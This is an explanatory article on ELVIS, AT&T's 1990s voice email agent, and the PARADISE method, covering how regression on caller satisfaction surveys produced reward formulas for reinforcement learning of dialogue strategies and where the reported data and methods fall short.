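# Regression models of user satisfaction as rewards in early dialogue agents: ELVIS and its successors

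## Why did early dialogue agents need a model of user satisfaction?

In the late 1990s, Marilyn Walker and colleagues at AT&T Labs built ELVIS (Email Voice Interactive System), a program that let people hear their email by telephone. They used it to test a new way of choosing how such a program should talk. Callers filled in a satisfaction survey after each call, and the researchers fitted a formula that predicted the survey score from things they could measure in the call. They then used the formula's output as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries different actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. Walker's *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2000) is the main account of the work. Counting successful calls is much easier than fitting a formula, so the researchers' choice needs some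 explanation.

### Telephone systems and their designers' choices

A telephone dialogue system of the 1990s had three main parts. The speech recogniser turned the caller's speech into words and gave them a confidence score. The dialogue manager worked out what the caller wanted, looked it up in a database or mailbox, and chose what to say next. A speech synthesiser spoke the reply. Researchers had built such systems for finding restaurants, searching car advertisements and making travel arrangements. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes one called NJFun, which told callers about things to do in New Jersey. The recogniser was the least reliable part. When a caller asked NJFun about "um winetasting in Lambertville in the morning", the recogniser produced "wineries the in the Lambertville in the morning".

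Designers spent much of their effort coping with errors like that one. A system could open with "How may I help you?" and let the caller talk freely, which was quick when speech recognition worked. Or it could ask for the place, then the time, and so on, which was slower but steered callers towards words it could recognise. It could confirm every item with the caller, or only the doubtful ones. Most callers would get what they rang for either way, but the choice affected how well the call went. Walker described the design of dialogue managers as "still more of an art than a science", and Singh and colleagues report a "genuine and spirited debate" among designers over these questions. They mention that some callers enjoy a system that keeps confirming, even needlessly, because it reassures them that they are being understood.

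Developers usually built a few versions of an agent by hand, had people call each one, and compared the results. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) illustrates the limits of this method with Danieli and Gerbino's comparison of two agents that gave out train times. Agent A confirmed explicitly, asking "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano? Yes or No?" Agent B included what it had understood in its next question, so that a caller who heard the wrong city could object while answering. Agent A completed more calls successfully and produced fewer inappropriate and repair utterances, but its dialogues were about twice as long. Danieli and Gerbino concluded that A was more robust, but they could not determine from their data whether its extra successes were worth the extra length.

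Comparing strategies by hand also does not scale, because a laboratory can test only a few of them with callers. NJFun had 42 points at which the system could choose between two reasonable actions, which gives 2<sup>42</sup>, or more than four trillion, possible strategies.

### Choosing what to say as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning offered a way around this because it evaluates single choices rather than whole systems. *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies* (Walker, Fromer and Narayanan, 1998) gives an example of such a choice. A caller says "Read my messages from Kim", and two messages match. The agent can list both and then read the first, list both and leave the caller to narrow the request, or list both and tell the caller what to say to hear each one.

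The *state* is the agent's summary of the call so far. Here, the summary is that the caller wants something read and that more than one message matches. Ideally the state includes everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next, which is called the Markov property, but in practice designers keep the summary short and leave some of this information out. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. In this literature, the actions are *dialogue strategies*, such as reading the first message at once. A *policy* assigns one strategy to each state. A *reward* is a number that measures how good an outcome was, and the agent may receive it only once, when the caller hangs up.

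The *utility* of a strategy in a state, also known as its Q-value, is the total reward the agent can expect if it uses that strategy now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. In symbols,

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $R(s,a)$ is any reward earned on the spot for using strategy $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the call then moves to state $s'$. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that calls end with a reward of either 0.5 or −0.5, and that nothing is earned on the way. If eight in ten calls end well after the agent reads the first message at once, that strategy has a utility of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. If only six in ten end well after the bare list, the list has a utility of 0.1. The agent should read. And 0.3 is now the value of arriving in this state, so the same sum can be done one step earlier, for whatever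 the agent said just before the caller asked for Kim's messages, and so on back to the greeting.

The agent chooses by the principle of maximum expected utility, under which the best action is the one whose outcomes have the highest utility on average. Given enough recorded calls, a computer can calculate these averages for every state. But the calculation starts from the utility of the dialogue's final state, and in the mid-1990s nobody had a good way to obtain that number. Walker and colleagues wrote in 1998 that until recently there had been no way of determining a function to assign it.

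### What should a finished call be worth?

Walker had run into the problem earlier, in work on human and simulated conversations. In the thesis *Informational Redundancy and Resource Bounds in Dialogue* (1993), Walker studied remarks that give the hearer no new information, and simulated conversations between pairs of artificial agents with limited attention and inference. *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning* (1996) gives the example of someone who says on the way to work, "Let's walk along Walnut St. It's shorter", to a companion who already knows that it is shorter. About 12% of the utterances in a set of radio phone-ins on personal finance were redundant in this sense. Such remarks are wasteful if the aim is to use as few utterances as possible, but in the simulations they helped when the agents could keep little in mind at once or when mistakes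 were penalized.

So changing the scoring could change the ranking of strategies. The thesis had already suggested that a program could learn its dialogue strategy by reinforcement, and described an experiment that used genetic algorithms for the learning. It also argued, as Walker recalls, that the lack of a performance function was a critical limitation of the approach. Walker rejected each of the three obvious candidates for that function as a reward on its own.

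User effort is easy to log in minutes or turns, but it depends on the task as well as the system, so a raw count is a poor measure of how well the agent did. Effort also doesn't trade off against the other measures at a fixed rate. Walker cites several studies in which making callers confirm every utterance significantly lowered their satisfaction without necessarily getting more tasks done.

Task completion may not separate one dialogue strategy from another, even though it seems the natural reward for a system built to complete a task. ELVIS was a fully working system, and callers could finish their tasks with any version of it. Walker argues that if completion had been the reward, learning would have found no difference between the strategies. This slightly overstates the case, because in Walker's own training data callers reported success in 87% of calls when the system led the conversation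 and in 80% when it let them lead. But the 1998 paper also reports an objective measure of success, on which the order was reversed, with scores of .81 and .83 respectively. Completion would have been a poor reward because the difference was small and its direction depended on how success was judged.

Walker objects to using satisfaction ratings alone because a system succeeds only if it helps the caller complete a task, and the ratings alone do not reflect this. A caller may hang up satisfied with a courteous, quick agent and still not know where the meeting is.

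Other researchers had also proposed treating strategy choice as optimisation, and each had to choose a reward. Biermann and Long (1996) planned an experiment with a tutor for students in their first programming class, which highlighted parts of a student's code and printed messages about what was wrong. The tutor would vary its style of instruction and receive a higher reward when the student responded faster. They reasoned that a slow response meant a heavy mental load, and that teaching should keep the load down. Response time is easy to collect automatically, but using it as a reward depends on that interpretation, and a student may also respond slowly because they are thinking the problem through.

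Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert developed the mathematics furthest. In 1997 they cast dialogue as a Markov decision process, the formal name for the system of states, actions and rewards described above, and left the designer to choose the objective. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000) describes that objective as a function "reflecting different dialog dimensions relevant for a given application". Their experiments used a travel-planning system and a simulated user that exchanged meanings with it directly, without speech. The system learned sensible strategies, such as collecting many of the traveller's constraints before querying the flight database. This shows that the learning works once an objective exists, but not that the objective is the right one, since a simulated user cannot provide evidence of real users' satisfaction. Mellish and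 colleagues (1998) similarly scored the texts produced by ILEX, an interactive museum guide, using experts' rules of thumb about good writing, and did not test the result on visitors.

### Satisfaction as the goal, regression as the means

In 1997, Walker, Litman, Kamm and Abella proposed using callers' own ratings to decide how to weigh task success against the costs of a dialogue. Their method, PARADISE ("paradigm for dialogue system evaluation"), starts with a hierarchy of objectives that has user satisfaction at the top. To increase satisfaction, the agent should maximise task success and minimise dialogue costs. The costs divide into efficiency, such as the number of utterances or the elapsed time, and quality, such as how often the caller had to repeat or correct something. The hierarchy does not specify how much each part matters, so PARADISE uses linear regression to estimate this.

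Linear regression predicts one measured quantity from a weighted sum of others, using the weights that minimize the total squared prediction error over all cases. The PARADISE paper demonstrates this on invented data for the two train agents. Each of sixteen imaginary users, eight per agent, has a satisfaction rating between 1 and 6, a measure of task success, a count of utterances and a count of repair utterances.

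These quantities come in different units, so the method first converts each to a *z score* by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. One user of Agent A needed 23 utterances, where the average was 38.6 and the standard deviation was 18.9. The z score is (23 − 38.6) / 18.9, or about −0.83, which means the call was 0.83 standard deviations shorter than average.

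With everything on the same scale, the sizes of the weights become comparable. Such *standardised weights* tell how many standard deviations the prediction moves when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the others stay put. For the invented data the result is

$$\text{Performance} = 0.40\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - 0.78\,\mathcal{N}(\text{repairs})$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ stands for the conversion to z scores and κ (kappa) for task success. Repairs weigh almost twice as much as success. The user with the 23 utterances succeeded completely and needed 10 repair utterances against an average of 18.5, which gives a predicted satisfaction of about 0.83 standard deviations above the mean. The actual rating, 4 out of 6, was 0.68 above it. The number of utterances has dropped out of the formula, though hardly because callers do not mind long calls. In these data long calls were nearly always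 the calls with many repairs (the correlation is 0.91), and once repairs are in, length adds little. The weights describe what predicts satisfaction, which need not be the same as what causes it.

*R-squared* measures how well the formula predicts satisfaction overall. It is the share of the variation in satisfaction that the formula accounts for, and it runs from 0, when the formula does no better than guessing the average every time, to 1, when every prediction is exact. Here it is 0.92, which is high because the data are invented and tidy. With ELVIS's real callers it was well under half that.

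Kappa deserves a word, since it is how PARADISE makes easy and hard tasks comparable. For each errand the experimenters write down the facts that should have changed hands, such as the departure city and the time of the train. If $P(A)$ is the proportion of facts that came through correctly and $P(E)$ the proportion that would match by luck, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means everything right. In a larger made-up set of a hundred calls per agent, Agent A gets 79.5% of the facts across and Agent B 59%. With luck accounting for 7.9%, their kappas are 0.777 and 0.555.

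The general formula has the same shape, with a weight on success and one on each cost. It adds these terms together, which assumes that a repair lowers satisfaction as much in a failed call as in a successful one. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that later data might contradict this assumption, and warn against applying a fitted formula to another agent or task without checking it. Within those limits, once the weights are known, experimenters can stop collecting surveys and calculate a single number for any logged call for which they have the measures. Reinforcement learning can then use that number as the utility of the call's final state.

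In the example, the formula also ranks train Agent B above Agent A, with average scores of 0.44 and −0.44, though with so few users the difference falls just short of statistical significance (p < .07). B scores higher because its users had far fewer repairs and gave higher ratings, even though they succeeded less often in this sample, with an average kappa of 0.66 against 0.83. Walker objected that satisfaction, used as a reward, may not reflect whether the task got done. PARADISE includes task success in the formula, but its weight depends on the callers' ratings.

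## What could ELVIS do, and what was left for it to learn?

A caller to ELVIS could ask for a summary of the inbox, select messages by sender or subject, and hear them read aloud. The researchers chose these functions after a Wizard-of-Oz study, an experiment in which a hidden person plays the system. Six people phoned the "wizard" to check their email, in 15 conversations totalling about 1,200 utterances. Walker, Hindle and colleagues counted 67 requests to read a message and 20 for a summary (*Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*). Callers seldom went through their mail in order of arrival. They usually asked what was in a folder and then for the messages that interested them (Walker, Fromer and colleagues, *What Can I Say?*, 1998).

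### Finding out about Kim's meeting

In the experiments with ELVIS, callers carried out tasks the researchers had made up. For the first task, the caller plays Susan, who is working at home and will go straight to a meeting when she gets to the office. Kim has promised to email the time and place. Fromer's master's thesis on ELVIS, *Learning Optimal Discourse Strategies in a Spoken Dialogue System* (1998), prints the inbox for this task. It holds six messages, two of them from Kim. One is about interviewing someone called Antonio, and the other gives the meeting's time and place as 10:00 in room 2D516.

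Under *system initiative*, ELVIS asks for one item at a time and tells the caller what to say. It announces the number of new messages and offers the words "Read", "Summarize" and "Help". When the caller says "Read", ELVIS asks whether to select by sender, by subject or in order of arrival. The caller says "Sender", and then "Kim" when ELVIS asks which sender. ELVIS lists Kim's two messages and, in Walker's example, starts to read the one about Antonio. The caller says "Next" and hears the one about the meeting. The caller speaks four times, one word each time, and at every step the recogniser has to handle only the few answers that fit the question.

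Under *mixed initiative*, the caller may state a whole request freely, and ELVIS steps in only when there is trouble. It opens with "I've got your mail" and waits. A caller who knows what to do says "Read me my messages from Kim", hears the same list and first message, and then says "Next message", which takes two utterances instead of four. In Walker's example, the caller falls silent for five seconds after the first message, and ELVIS lists the available commands.

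Under mixed initiative, the recogniser has to handle many more possible sentences, and callers have to find out what they can say to ELVIS. In the 1997 version, one main state of the mixed-initiative program handled what took eight states in the system-initiative program.

### Three ways to read and three ways to summarise

Besides the three ways of presenting Kim's two messages, ELVIS has three ways of answering a request for a summary. The table names all six and gives part of each prompt.

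| Strategy | What ELVIS does | Part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Read-First | Lists the matching messages and reads the first | "The first message is titled, 'Interviewing Antonio.'" |
| Read-Summary-Only | Lists them and stops | "1 message about 'Interviewing Antonio' and 1 message about 'Meeting Today.'" |
| Read-Choice-Prompt | Lists them and tells the caller how to pick one | "To hear the messages, say, 'Interviewing Antonio' or 'Meeting.'" |
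| Summarize-System | Picks sender or subject according to the folder | "there's 1 message from Kim, 2 messages from Noah" |
| Summarize-Both | Gives sender and subject for every message | "From Michael, there's 1 message about 'Evaluation group meeting.'" |
| Summarize-Choice-Prompt | Asks the caller which to use | "Summarize by subject, by sender, or both?" |

Each strategy has a drawback. Read-First may start with a message the caller doesn't want, as it does here, though the caller can interrupt. Read-Summary-Only leaves the caller to work out the next command. Read-Choice-Prompt supplies the command but makes the prompt longer. Among the summaries, Summarize-Both is the most complete but takes the longest to hear, and Summarize-Choice-Prompt requires an extra exchange. Summarize-System lists senders in the main inbox and subjects in a folder of messages from one person, where the sender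 is already known. For Susan's errand, a list of senders would show that Kim has written twice but not which message concerns the meeting.

### What the designers fixed by hand

Everything else ELVIS said followed fixed rules that the designers wrote and that learning did not change. Each point in the call had its own help prompt for callers who said "Help", timeout prompts for callers who said nothing, and rejection prompts for when the recogniser's confidence was too low. For instance, if a caller stayed silent after "Which sender?", ELVIS named the senders in the inbox and asked again. If it did not recognise the word "Sender", it said that it did not understand and repeated the three options.

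These prompts differed between the two initiative styles, so choosing a style also fixed the opening, the recogniser vocabulary and the help given to callers who got lost. This matters most for mixed initiative, where new callers depended on the help and timeout prompts to learn what they could say. Learning could show which style worked better as a whole, but not whether a clearer timeout prompt would have improved mixed initiative.

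The designers also made ELVIS keep each strategy for the rest of the call, to avoid confusing callers. It chose an initiative style just after the caller gave a name, and a reading and a summary strategy when the caller first needed them. A single call could therefore show only one of 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations. For example, no caller heard a full summary first and a shorter one later. But the learning method treated each state separately, so it could produce a policy that switched strategies in a way no caller had experienced.

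### From 13 variables to 18 states

ELVIS tracked 13 variables to run a call. Some described the request, such as whether the caller wanted to read or summarise and how many messages matched. Others described the latest turn, such as whether the caller had been silent or had asked for help. Three recorded the initiative, reading and summary strategies in use.

Walker puts the number of possible states at 110,592, but the values listed in the same paper multiply to 331,776. This is exactly three times as many, so the printed total may leave out a variable with three values. Most of the combinations cannot occur. For example, all the other variables keep their starting values until the caller has given a name.

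A few hundred calls could never cover so many states. For learning, Walker therefore kept only four variables:

- whether ELVIS knows the caller's name;
- the initiative style, if ELVIS has chosen one;
- task progress, meaning whether the caller has finished none, one or both of the errands in the call;
- the caller's current goal, which is to read, to summarise, or not yet known.

These give 18 states that matter. In five of them ELVIS has only one thing it can do, such as asking for the caller's name. One state offers the choice between system and mixed initiative. The other twelve cover every mix of two initiative styles, three levels of progress and two goals, and each offers three strategies. The number of policies is therefore

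$$2 \times 3^{12} = 1{,}062{,}882.$$

This figure overstates the size of the problem. A policy that opens with system initiative never reaches the six mixed-initiative states, so its choices for those states have no effect. Likewise, a policy that opens with mixed initiative never reaches the system-initiative states. Only 2 × 3<sup>6</sup> = 1,458 policies would behave differently from one another. Walker grants that the experiment was small enough that researchers might have compared the strategies in the traditional way, and says its purpose was to test whether the method was feasible.

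The smaller set of states also loses information. In Fromer's example, two different choices lead to the same later state, from which half the calls end with a value of 0.9 and half with −0.3. The later state gets the average value, 0.3, and so do both choices, even if all the good calls followed one choice and all the bad calls followed the other. Fromer avoided this by adding a record of the strategies in use to every later state.

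Walker's four variables record which initiative strategy ELVIS used, but not which reading or summary strategy. Walker writes that they still give different strategies distinct paths through the call. For reading and summaries, however, the paths can differ only in the states that follow, for instance in whether the caller finishes an errand. Once two calls reach the same state, the learning algorithm has no record of which reading strategy each caller heard.

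Only an experimenter knows the value of task progress. The researchers had written the errands, so they knew that Susan needed the details of Kim's meeting and then a phone number from Lee. When people check their own mail, there is no such list, and ELVIS has no way to detect whether the message it just read was the one the caller wanted. A policy that depends on task progress therefore needs a substitute for it in ordinary service. Fromer suggested counting an errand as finished whenever the caller hears a message, reasoning that the caller has either found something useful or ruled the message out.

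### Who called

The researchers collected their calls in three rounds.

| Round | Callers | What varied | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 trial | 12 administrative assistants and researchers | Initiative style, six callers each | 36 |
| First main experiment | 36 AT&T summer interns | Initiative style, 18 callers each | 108 |
| Second main experiment | 31 MIT students, after a tutorial | Reading and summary strategies, under system initiative only | 124 |

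Callers read their instructions on a web page, rang ELVIS, and afterwards reported what they had found out on a form and completed a satisfaction survey. Each of the three main calls involved two tasks and had its own inbox. The inboxes were small, and the researchers never put a message the caller needed among the first two. They also told callers to avoid listening to messages they did not need. This set-up favoured callers who asked for messages by sender or subject over those who went through the inbox in order.

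The interns had little experience with speech interfaces, and many were not native speakers of English. Their instructions contained no examples of what to say, because Walker and colleagues wanted to use the same instructions for both initiative styles and to measure how often callers needed help. This design was reasonable, but it put mixed initiative at a disadvantage, because its opening line gave new callers no hint of what to say, while the first system-initiative prompt included examples.

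The MIT students had more preparation. Before the three main calls, a tutorial led them step by step through a practice call, in which they had to find a phone number and the sender of a fax. Each student then used a different version of ELVIS in each of the three main calls.

Fromer's answer key seems to have the wrong time for Kim's meeting. It gives 10:30, but the message in the inbox gives 10:00. The 1997 version of the message had 10:30, so the key was probably not updated. If the researchers marked forms against it, they marked correct answers as errors. This would have lowered kappa, the objective measure of success, but would not have affected the callers' own reports of whether they had completed the task, which the later reward formulas use.

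### Making the numbers agree

The published total of 124 calls apparently includes the tutorial, because 31 students making three calls each would have made only 93, while four calls each gives exactly 124. The degrees of freedom reported for Fromer's regression support this reading, since they imply 232 calls, which is 108 plus 124. Fromer's satisfaction formula therefore seems to have been fitted partly to calls in which the instructions told people what to do next.

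Walker's 2000 paper reports 219 training calls from 73 users, or three per person, so the count apparently excludes the tutorials. But the 36 interns and 31 students add up to only 67 people, and none of the papers identifies the other six.

Judging by the averages, they were probably the six mixed-initiative callers from the 1997 trial. Mixed-initiative interns averaged 17.59 turns and 1.67 rejections (turns in which ELVIS said it had not understood) per call, while the 1997 callers averaged 15.33 and 1.33. Pooling the interns' 54 calls with the 18 from 1997 gives 17.0 turns and 1.6 rejections, the figures Walker prints for mixed-initiative training calls. The overall average for 72 mixed-initiative and 147 system-initiative calls also matches the printed 20.0 turns. Adding the six people who later tested the learned policy would give the same total number of people, but they used system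 initiative and so could not have changed the mixed-initiative averages.

If this is right, a quarter of the mixed-initiative training calls came from an older version of ELVIS, which responded slowly and which the researchers later sped up. The 1997 system-initiative version asked an extra question before it got to the sender's name, which may be why Walker left out its callers.

### What the calls could not separate

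The researchers assigned the interns to the two initiative styles at random, so the interns' calls allow a fair comparison. Pooling them with the students' calls makes the comparison unfair, because all the callers who had been through the tutorial used system initiative, and any benefit from the tutorial or the change of population is credited to that style. Interns using system initiative took an average of 25.9 turns per call, considerably more than the students, whose three versions averaged between 18.8 and 20.5. Pooling therefore makes the size of system initiative's advantage in satisfaction unreliable, but the advantage already existed among the interns alone, at 26.6 against 23.7.

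None of the students' calls used mixed initiative, so they also provide no evidence about how best to read or summarise under it. Six of the twelve states with three options use mixed initiative. Walker lists a preferred strategy for each of the six and says the training version of ELVIS explored all its choices at random. But Fromer's account of the two experiments includes no comparison of reading or summary strategies under mixed initiative, so it is unclear what those preferences are based on.

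A more serious problem concerns the reading and summary strategies themselves. To separate their effects, the researchers would have had to try each reading strategy with each way of summarising, which makes nine versions. Fromer's table of results has only three columns, and each carries the names of one reading strategy and one summary strategy:

- Read-First with Summarize-System;
- Read-Summary-Only with Summarize-Choice-Prompt;
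- Read-Choice-Prompt with Summarize-Both.

Most of the evidence points to three fixed pairs of strategies, although Fromer writes of exploring "the space of strategy combinations", which could mean all nine. Each student used three versions of ELVIS, one per task. Fromer's tables of learned utilities, which give values after every fifth call, are also consistent with fixed pairs. After five calls, only Read-First and Summarize-System have nonzero values, and by the tenth call both strategies in each of the other two pairs do too.

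Because the strategies were tested in fixed pairs, their separate effects are hard to distinguish. The version with Read-First and Summarize-System had the highest average satisfaction, 28.86 against 28.42 and 27.31, but callers may have liked the reading, the summaries, or both. Reinforcement learning does not remove this ambiguity, because both strategies used in a call receive the same final reward. Calls without a summary could help isolate the reading strategy, but callers decided whether to ask for one, and those who did not may have differed in other ways. The students' calls also could not show whether Read-First would have worked better with Summarize-Both, because none of the students seems to have heard that combination.

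## How was a questionnaire turned into a formula?

After each call to ELVIS, callers filled in a survey of nine multiple-choice questions. The researchers added up the answers to get a *user satisfaction score*, then used regression to find which measurements of the call predicted it. Between 1997 and 2000 they did this four times, on partly overlapping sets of calls, and published four different formulas. All four give the most weight to how well ELVIS understood the caller. Counterintuitively, two of them also give a call a higher score the more often ELVIS said it had not understood.

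### The survey

Fromer prints the whole survey. The table shortens the questions and adds the points for each answer, following the description in the thesis.

| Question | Answers on offer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Was ELVIS easy to understand? | Very easy to very difficult | 1–5 |
| Did ELVIS understand what you said? | Almost never to almost always | 1–5 |
| Was it easy to find the message you wanted? | Very easy to very difficult | 1–5 |
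| Was the pace appropriate? | Too fast, through just right, to too slow | 1–5 |
| Did you know what you could say? | Almost never to almost always | 1–5 |
| How often was ELVIS slow to reply? | Almost never to almost always | 1–5 |
| Did ELVIS work the way you expected? | Yes, no | 1–2 |
| How did it compare with touch-tone voice mail? | Much better to much worse | 1–5 |
| Would you use it regularly when away from your desk? | Yes, maybe, no | 1–3 |

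No question asks how satisfied the caller was overall. Most of the questions mention "this conversation" because the researchers wanted a rating of the call just finished rather than of ELVIS in general. The choice of questions also partly determines which measures predict the total. One question asks whether ELVIS understood the caller, so any decent measure of speech recognition is bound to predict some of the total.

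The papers give different ranges for that total. The 1998 paper on learning by Walker and colleagues gives 0 to 33, Fromer gives 0 to 43, and Walker gives 8 to 40. A total of 0 is impossible if every answer earns at least one point. With the points in the table, the nine questions would run from 9 to 40. Eight questions worth one to five points each would run from 8 to 40, and Fromer's list of survey measures names only eight, leaving out the comparison with voice mail. The scores themselves seem not to have changed, because the 1998 paper and the thesis print the same averages for the interns. The range doesn't affect the formulas, which use standard deviations, but it does affect how satisfied the callers look. The system-initiative interns' average of 26.6 is near the top of a scale that ends at 33 but closer to the middle of one that ends at 43.

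The conversion of answers into points matters more, because it decides how much each question counts. With Fromer's points, a caller who says that ELVIS did not work as expected loses one point, while a caller who finds it constantly sluggish can lose four. Walker writes instead that every answer was mapped into the range 1 to 5, in which case the yes-or-no question could also change the total by four. The best answer to the question about pace is in the middle, so a sensible score would give "just right" the most points and answers on either side fewer, but none of the papers gives the rule.

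Adding up the answers can also hide differences. In the 1997 trial, callers using mixed initiative gave ELVIS lower marks for understanding them and for being easy to understand, and they were more likely to find the pace too slow. Yet Walker and colleagues report no significant difference in total scores between these callers and those using system initiative. With six callers per style, only a large difference in the total would have been significant.

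### What the researchers measured

The other half of the data came from the calls themselves. ELVIS logged what it said and heard, which gave the number of turns on each side, rejections, timeout prompts, and times a caller said "Help" or "Cancel". The recordings gave the length of each call in seconds. Someone also had to listen to the recordings to mark each *barge-in*, where the caller interrupted ELVIS.

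The *mean recognition score* (MRS) took the most labour. A person compared each recorded utterance with the recogniser's log and worked out what share of the meaning it had captured. "Read my messages from Kim" contains two concepts, the command to read and the sender's name, so if ELVIS caught only "Read", the utterance scored 0.5. In the 1998 paper and Fromer's thesis, the MRS is the average of these scores over the call. In the 2000 paper, Walker combines that average with the number of rejections but doesn't say how, which matters when interpreting the strange weight on rejections.

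Walker also divided the number of rejections, barge-ins and similar events in each call by the number of utterances, and used these proportions instead of the raw counts. The aim by then was a formula that might carry over to other systems and tasks. Raw counts were unlikely to do so, because two rejections matter much more in a call of ten turns than in one of fifty.

### Asking callers whether they had succeeded

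PARADISE was designed to measure task success with kappa, which corrects for matches that occur by chance. In *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues calculate kappa for each call from the share of its facts that match the answer key. If half the facts would match by chance, as the researchers estimated for the 1997 trial, a caller who gets four out of five facts right scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

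None of the four ELVIS formulas contains kappa. In 1997, callers completed the task in 33 of 36 calls, so kappa varied too little to have much chance of predicting satisfaction. The later formulas instead use *perceived task completion* (Comp), the caller's own yes-or-no answer to "Did you complete the task?" Walker explains in a footnote that, in earlier results, the caller's perception of success predicted satisfaction better than kappa did. The apparently wrong meeting time in Fromer's answer key may have contributed to this difference.

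Comp predicts better, which is unsurprising because callers answered it on the same form as the satisfaction questions, immediately before them, so their mood could affect both. A caller who unknowingly copied down the wrong room would also answer yes, and might be happy with the call. This helps in predicting satisfaction, but Walker's own objection to satisfaction ratings applies when Comp is used in a reward, because a formula that includes it does not measure whether the caller got the right information.

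A practical argument for Comp is that Kappa requires an answer key, which nobody has outside an experiment. Walker and colleagues point out that in a field study, deciding whether a user has accomplished the task usually takes a subjective judgement anyway. With Comp, that judgement at least comes from the user, who knows what the task was.

### Choosing the predictors and weighing them

As in the invented train example, the researchers first converted every measure to z scores. They then ran a regression on all the measures to find which ones had weights clearly different from zero, and a second regression on only those. The published weights come from the second run, because dropping a measure changes the weights of the ones that remain. For the 2000 paper, Walker used stepwise regression, which automates the selection by adding or removing measures in stages.

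The table sets the results side by side. A dash means that the measure is not in the formula.

| Formula | Calls | MRS | Comp | Length of the call | Rejections | Barge-ins | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 trial | 36 | .63 | – | −.32 user turns | – | – | 42% |
| 1998 paper | 108 | .47 | .21 | −.15 elapsed time | – | – | 38% |
| Fromer's thesis | 232 | .54 | .25 | −.34 elapsed time, +.26 system turns | +.20 | −.10 | 37% |
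| Walker 2000 | 197 | .54 | .27 | – | +.15 (share) | −.09 (share) | 39% |

The number of calls in the last row follows from the statistics Walker reports. It is 22 fewer than the 219 calls in the training set, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Unfinished surveys are a likely reason.

The selection of predictors was fairly lenient. Elapsed time in the 1998 formula has a p-value of .07 and barge-ins in Fromer's have one of .09, both above the usual threshold of .05. The researchers also used the same calls to choose the predictors and estimate their weights, which tends to make the chosen predictors look more reliable than they are.

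Recognition and perceived completion have the steadiest weights in the table. The weight on recognition stays between .47 and .63, and the weight on Comp, where it appears, stays between .21 and .27. Mixed-initiative calls were shorter than system-initiative calls (15.3 user turns against 21.9), but ELVIS understood less of what callers said (a recognition score of .72 against .90). Because the 1997 formula weights recognition about twice as heavily as turns, system initiative scored higher on average (.214 against −.213). Danieli and Gerbino had been unable to resolve this kind of trade-off for their train agents.

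Callers could not see their recognition score, but they noticed the effects of poor recognition, such as having to repeat themselves. In *What Can I Say?*, Walker and colleagues suggest that these effects may be what callers disliked. Interns using mixed initiative, where recognition was poorer, heard 4.15 timeout prompts per call, compared with 2.24 under system initiative, and ELVIS also rejected more of what they said. The recognition score may have such a large weight because it is a proxy for several annoyances.

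Call length is the inconsistent part of the formulas. It appears first as user turns, then as elapsed time, then as elapsed time and system turns together, and the last formula omits it. These measures overlap heavily, as utterances and repairs did in the train example, so small differences in the data can determine which of them the regression keeps. The changes don't necessarily mean that callers felt differently about long calls.

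Fromer's formula shows how odd the weights can look when a formula includes overlapping measures. It subtracts .34 for elapsed time but adds .26 for system turns. In a dialogue of fixed length, more turns mean shorter ones, so the positive weight may reflect a preference for brisk exchanges over long speeches. If time and turns both rise by one standard deviation, the score falls by .08. Fromer also fitted a version without elapsed time, for scoring single states. Its weight on system turns is −.09, so the positive weight in the first formula depended on including elapsed time.

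### How well the formula predicts satisfaction

Walker's 2000 formula accounts for 39% of the variation in satisfaction. Its errors have a standard deviation about 78% as large as those from guessing the average score for every call, since √(1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.78. That is an improvement, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about how any one caller felt. The formula is more useful for comparing averages over many calls, provided that its errors do not consistently favour one strategy.

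Some of the remaining variation probably comes from the callers. In the 1997 trial, people differed significantly in how they answered five of the nine questions, including those on pace, sluggishness and voice mail. The formula has no term for who is calling, so it applies the same weights to everyone.

Walker used tenfold cross-validation to test whether the formula would hold for calls it had not been fitted to. In each of ten rounds, the formula was fitted to a random 90% of the calls and used to predict satisfaction in the other 10%. R-squared averaged 37% on the calls used for fitting and 38% on those held out. A formula fitted to quirks of its data would have done much worse on the held-out calls, so with four predictors and about 200 calls, overfitting does not seem to have been a problem. The standard error of the held-out figure was .06, which implies a standard deviation of about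 .19 across the ten rounds. The results must therefore have varied a good deal between rounds, each of which held out only about 20 calls.

Walker concludes that the formula should generalise to new ELVIS dialogues. The test supports this for calls like those in the training set, but Walker held out individual calls rather than people. Each person had made three calls, so most held-out calls would have come from someone whose other calls helped to fit the formula. All the calls also involved the same six errands and the same small inboxes.

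### Scoring two calls

The 2000 formula, with each measure as a z score, is

$$\text{Performance} = .27\,\text{Comp} + .54\,\text{MRS} - .09\,\text{BargeIn\%} + .15\,\text{Rejection\%}$$

Ana and Ben are two invented callers. Ana gets everything she called for. ELVIS understands nearly everything she says and never rejects an utterance, and she often interrupts it because she knows what she wants. Ben seldom interrupts, and he hangs up without getting Lee's phone number after ELVIS misunderstands him several times and twice asks him to repeat himself.

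Converting the calls to z scores requires the average and standard deviation of each measure. Walker reports the averages but not the standard deviations. Comp is a yes-or-no answer, and 85% of callers said yes, so its standard deviation can be calculated from its average. The other three standard deviations used here are invented.

| Measure | Average | Standard deviation | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
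| Comp | .85 | .36 | 1, z = 0.42 | 0, z = −2.38 |
| MRS | .82 | .15 | .97, z = 1 | .67, z = −1 |
| Barge-in share | .18 | .15 | .33, z = 1 | .03, z = −1 |
| Rejection share | .05 | .05 | 0, z = −1 | .10, z = 1 |

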